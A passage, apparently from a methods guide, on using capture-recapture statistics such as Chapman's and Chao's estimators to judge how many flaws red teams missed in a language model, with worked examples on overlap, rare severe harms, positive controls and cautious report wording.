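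### No overlap, complete overlap and very few findings

If two teams find 40 flaws each and share none, Chapman's formula gives 1,680. This number comes mostly from the 1 that the formula adds to the overlap, so the organisers shouldn't report it as an estimate. They can instead report that the total is probably higher than about 570, because with fewer equally findable flaws, two independent teams would have less than a 5% chance of sharing none. Before publishing this lower limit, they should rule out simpler explanations for the lack of overlap. The teams may have searched separate areas or held back findings they expected others to report, or the matching rule may have treated every rewording as a new flaw.

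Chao's formula has a fallback for when no two teams found the same flaw. If four teams found 120 flaws, none of them shared, it gives an estimated total of 5,475. That estimate is best read as a sign that the exercise couldn't measure the total.

If both teams find the same 40 flaws, the two-sample formula gives a total of 40. Allowing for chance, they probably missed no more than 3, provided they worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find. *Richness Estimation and Completeness*, a guide to these methods for ecologists, likewise treats the absence of species seen only once as a sign that almost none remain unseen.

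High overlap between red teams' findings is at least as likely to come from a leak or a shared tool as from the teams having found nearly every flaw within their reach. It could also arise because findings were matched only by harm. The organisers should check the order in which each team found the flaws and the failed attempts in the logs. If these show that the two teams searched separately, the teams have probably found nearly everything within their reach, and the random stream can show how much lies beyond it.

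Very short lists are harder to interpret. If each team finds 5 flaws, Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 35 when the lists share no flaws, 17 when they share one and 11 when they share two, so a single match can halve the estimate. The organisers should publish the list of flaws and the effort spent, without an estimated total. Planted flaws are particularly useful here because they help explain why the lists are short. Two teams that find 18 of 20 planted flaws but only a few natural ones were probably testing a robust model. If they found only 3 of the 20, the short lists more likely reflect weak teams.

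### A small remainder and rare severe flaws

Even if an exercise goes well, every check agrees, and the estimated number of unseen flaws is only 5, the organisers cannot conclude that the model has no severe flaw. If each of four teams has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, all four will miss it 96% of the time. The organisers would see almost the same table whether or not that flaw existed, so the table provides almost no evidence either way.

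Kaur works out the equivalent result for test prompts. The table shows the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful answers would give none on 520 independent prompts, and how many prompts would bring that chance below 5%.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
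| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against common failures. When testing whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, even one harmful answer among the 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five. Below a rate of about 1 in 750, a clean result is weaker evidence than a single harmful answer, and a larger test soon becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that if a test is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds that the model is safe when the harm rate in question is below about 1 in 70,000.

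A skilled campaign can provide much more evidence than random prompts if it reliably distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence when the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

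Organisers who care about severe harms can use a *positive control*, a model known to have a severe failure, to measure how often teams find such a failure when it is present. They can make one by planting a harmless stand-in for a weapons flaw in a copy of the target. They should report severe harms separately, because a general count would hide them among dozens of minor flaws. The report should include the number of independent campaigns and how often the same teams found the failure in the control.

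### Wording the report

The counts in the four-team example support this claim:

> Four teams found 120 distinct flaws in this version of the model. If the teams worked independently, the overlap between their findings implies that such teams could find at least about 206 flaws in total. The 95% interval for this minimum is 167 to 276.

They don't support this one:

> The teams found 58% of the model's flaws. Only 86 remain, and they are unlikely to be serious.

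The 58% is the 120 flaws the teams found divided by the estimated total of 206. Because 206 is a lower bound, 58% is closer to an upper bound on the share they found, and 86 is a minimum for the number they missed. The counts don't measure how serious the missed flaws are.

The difference can affect the decision to release a model. If the total is 206, the 120 flaws found are 58% of it, which just passes the 57% rule from software inspection. The analysis plan instead uses the upper end of the interval, 276, which lowers the share to 43%, so the developer has to test again. This keeps a minimum from being treated as a best guess, though it doesn't fully correct for flaws that are hard to find.

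If only two teams took part, the report should give the range for the total and the assumption behind it together: "The total is between 136 and 328 if the odds ratio is between 0.5 and 2." The next sentence should explain why the organisers chose that range for the odds ratio.

Every version also needs a sentence on scope. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, which uses Chao's method to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt a search has missed, gives a good example. It states that its estimate covers what its own sampling process has not yet drawn and excludes anything that no process could find. A red-team report can do the same by naming the teams' methods, access and languages, and stating that the total excludes flaws the teams could not have found with these.

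The report should list any departure from the analysis plan and give the results of all five checks, including those that failed. It should also include the full table of 15 counts, which contains no information about how to exploit the flaws. With the table, a reader who thinks two of the teams were too similar can remove one and recalculate the total.
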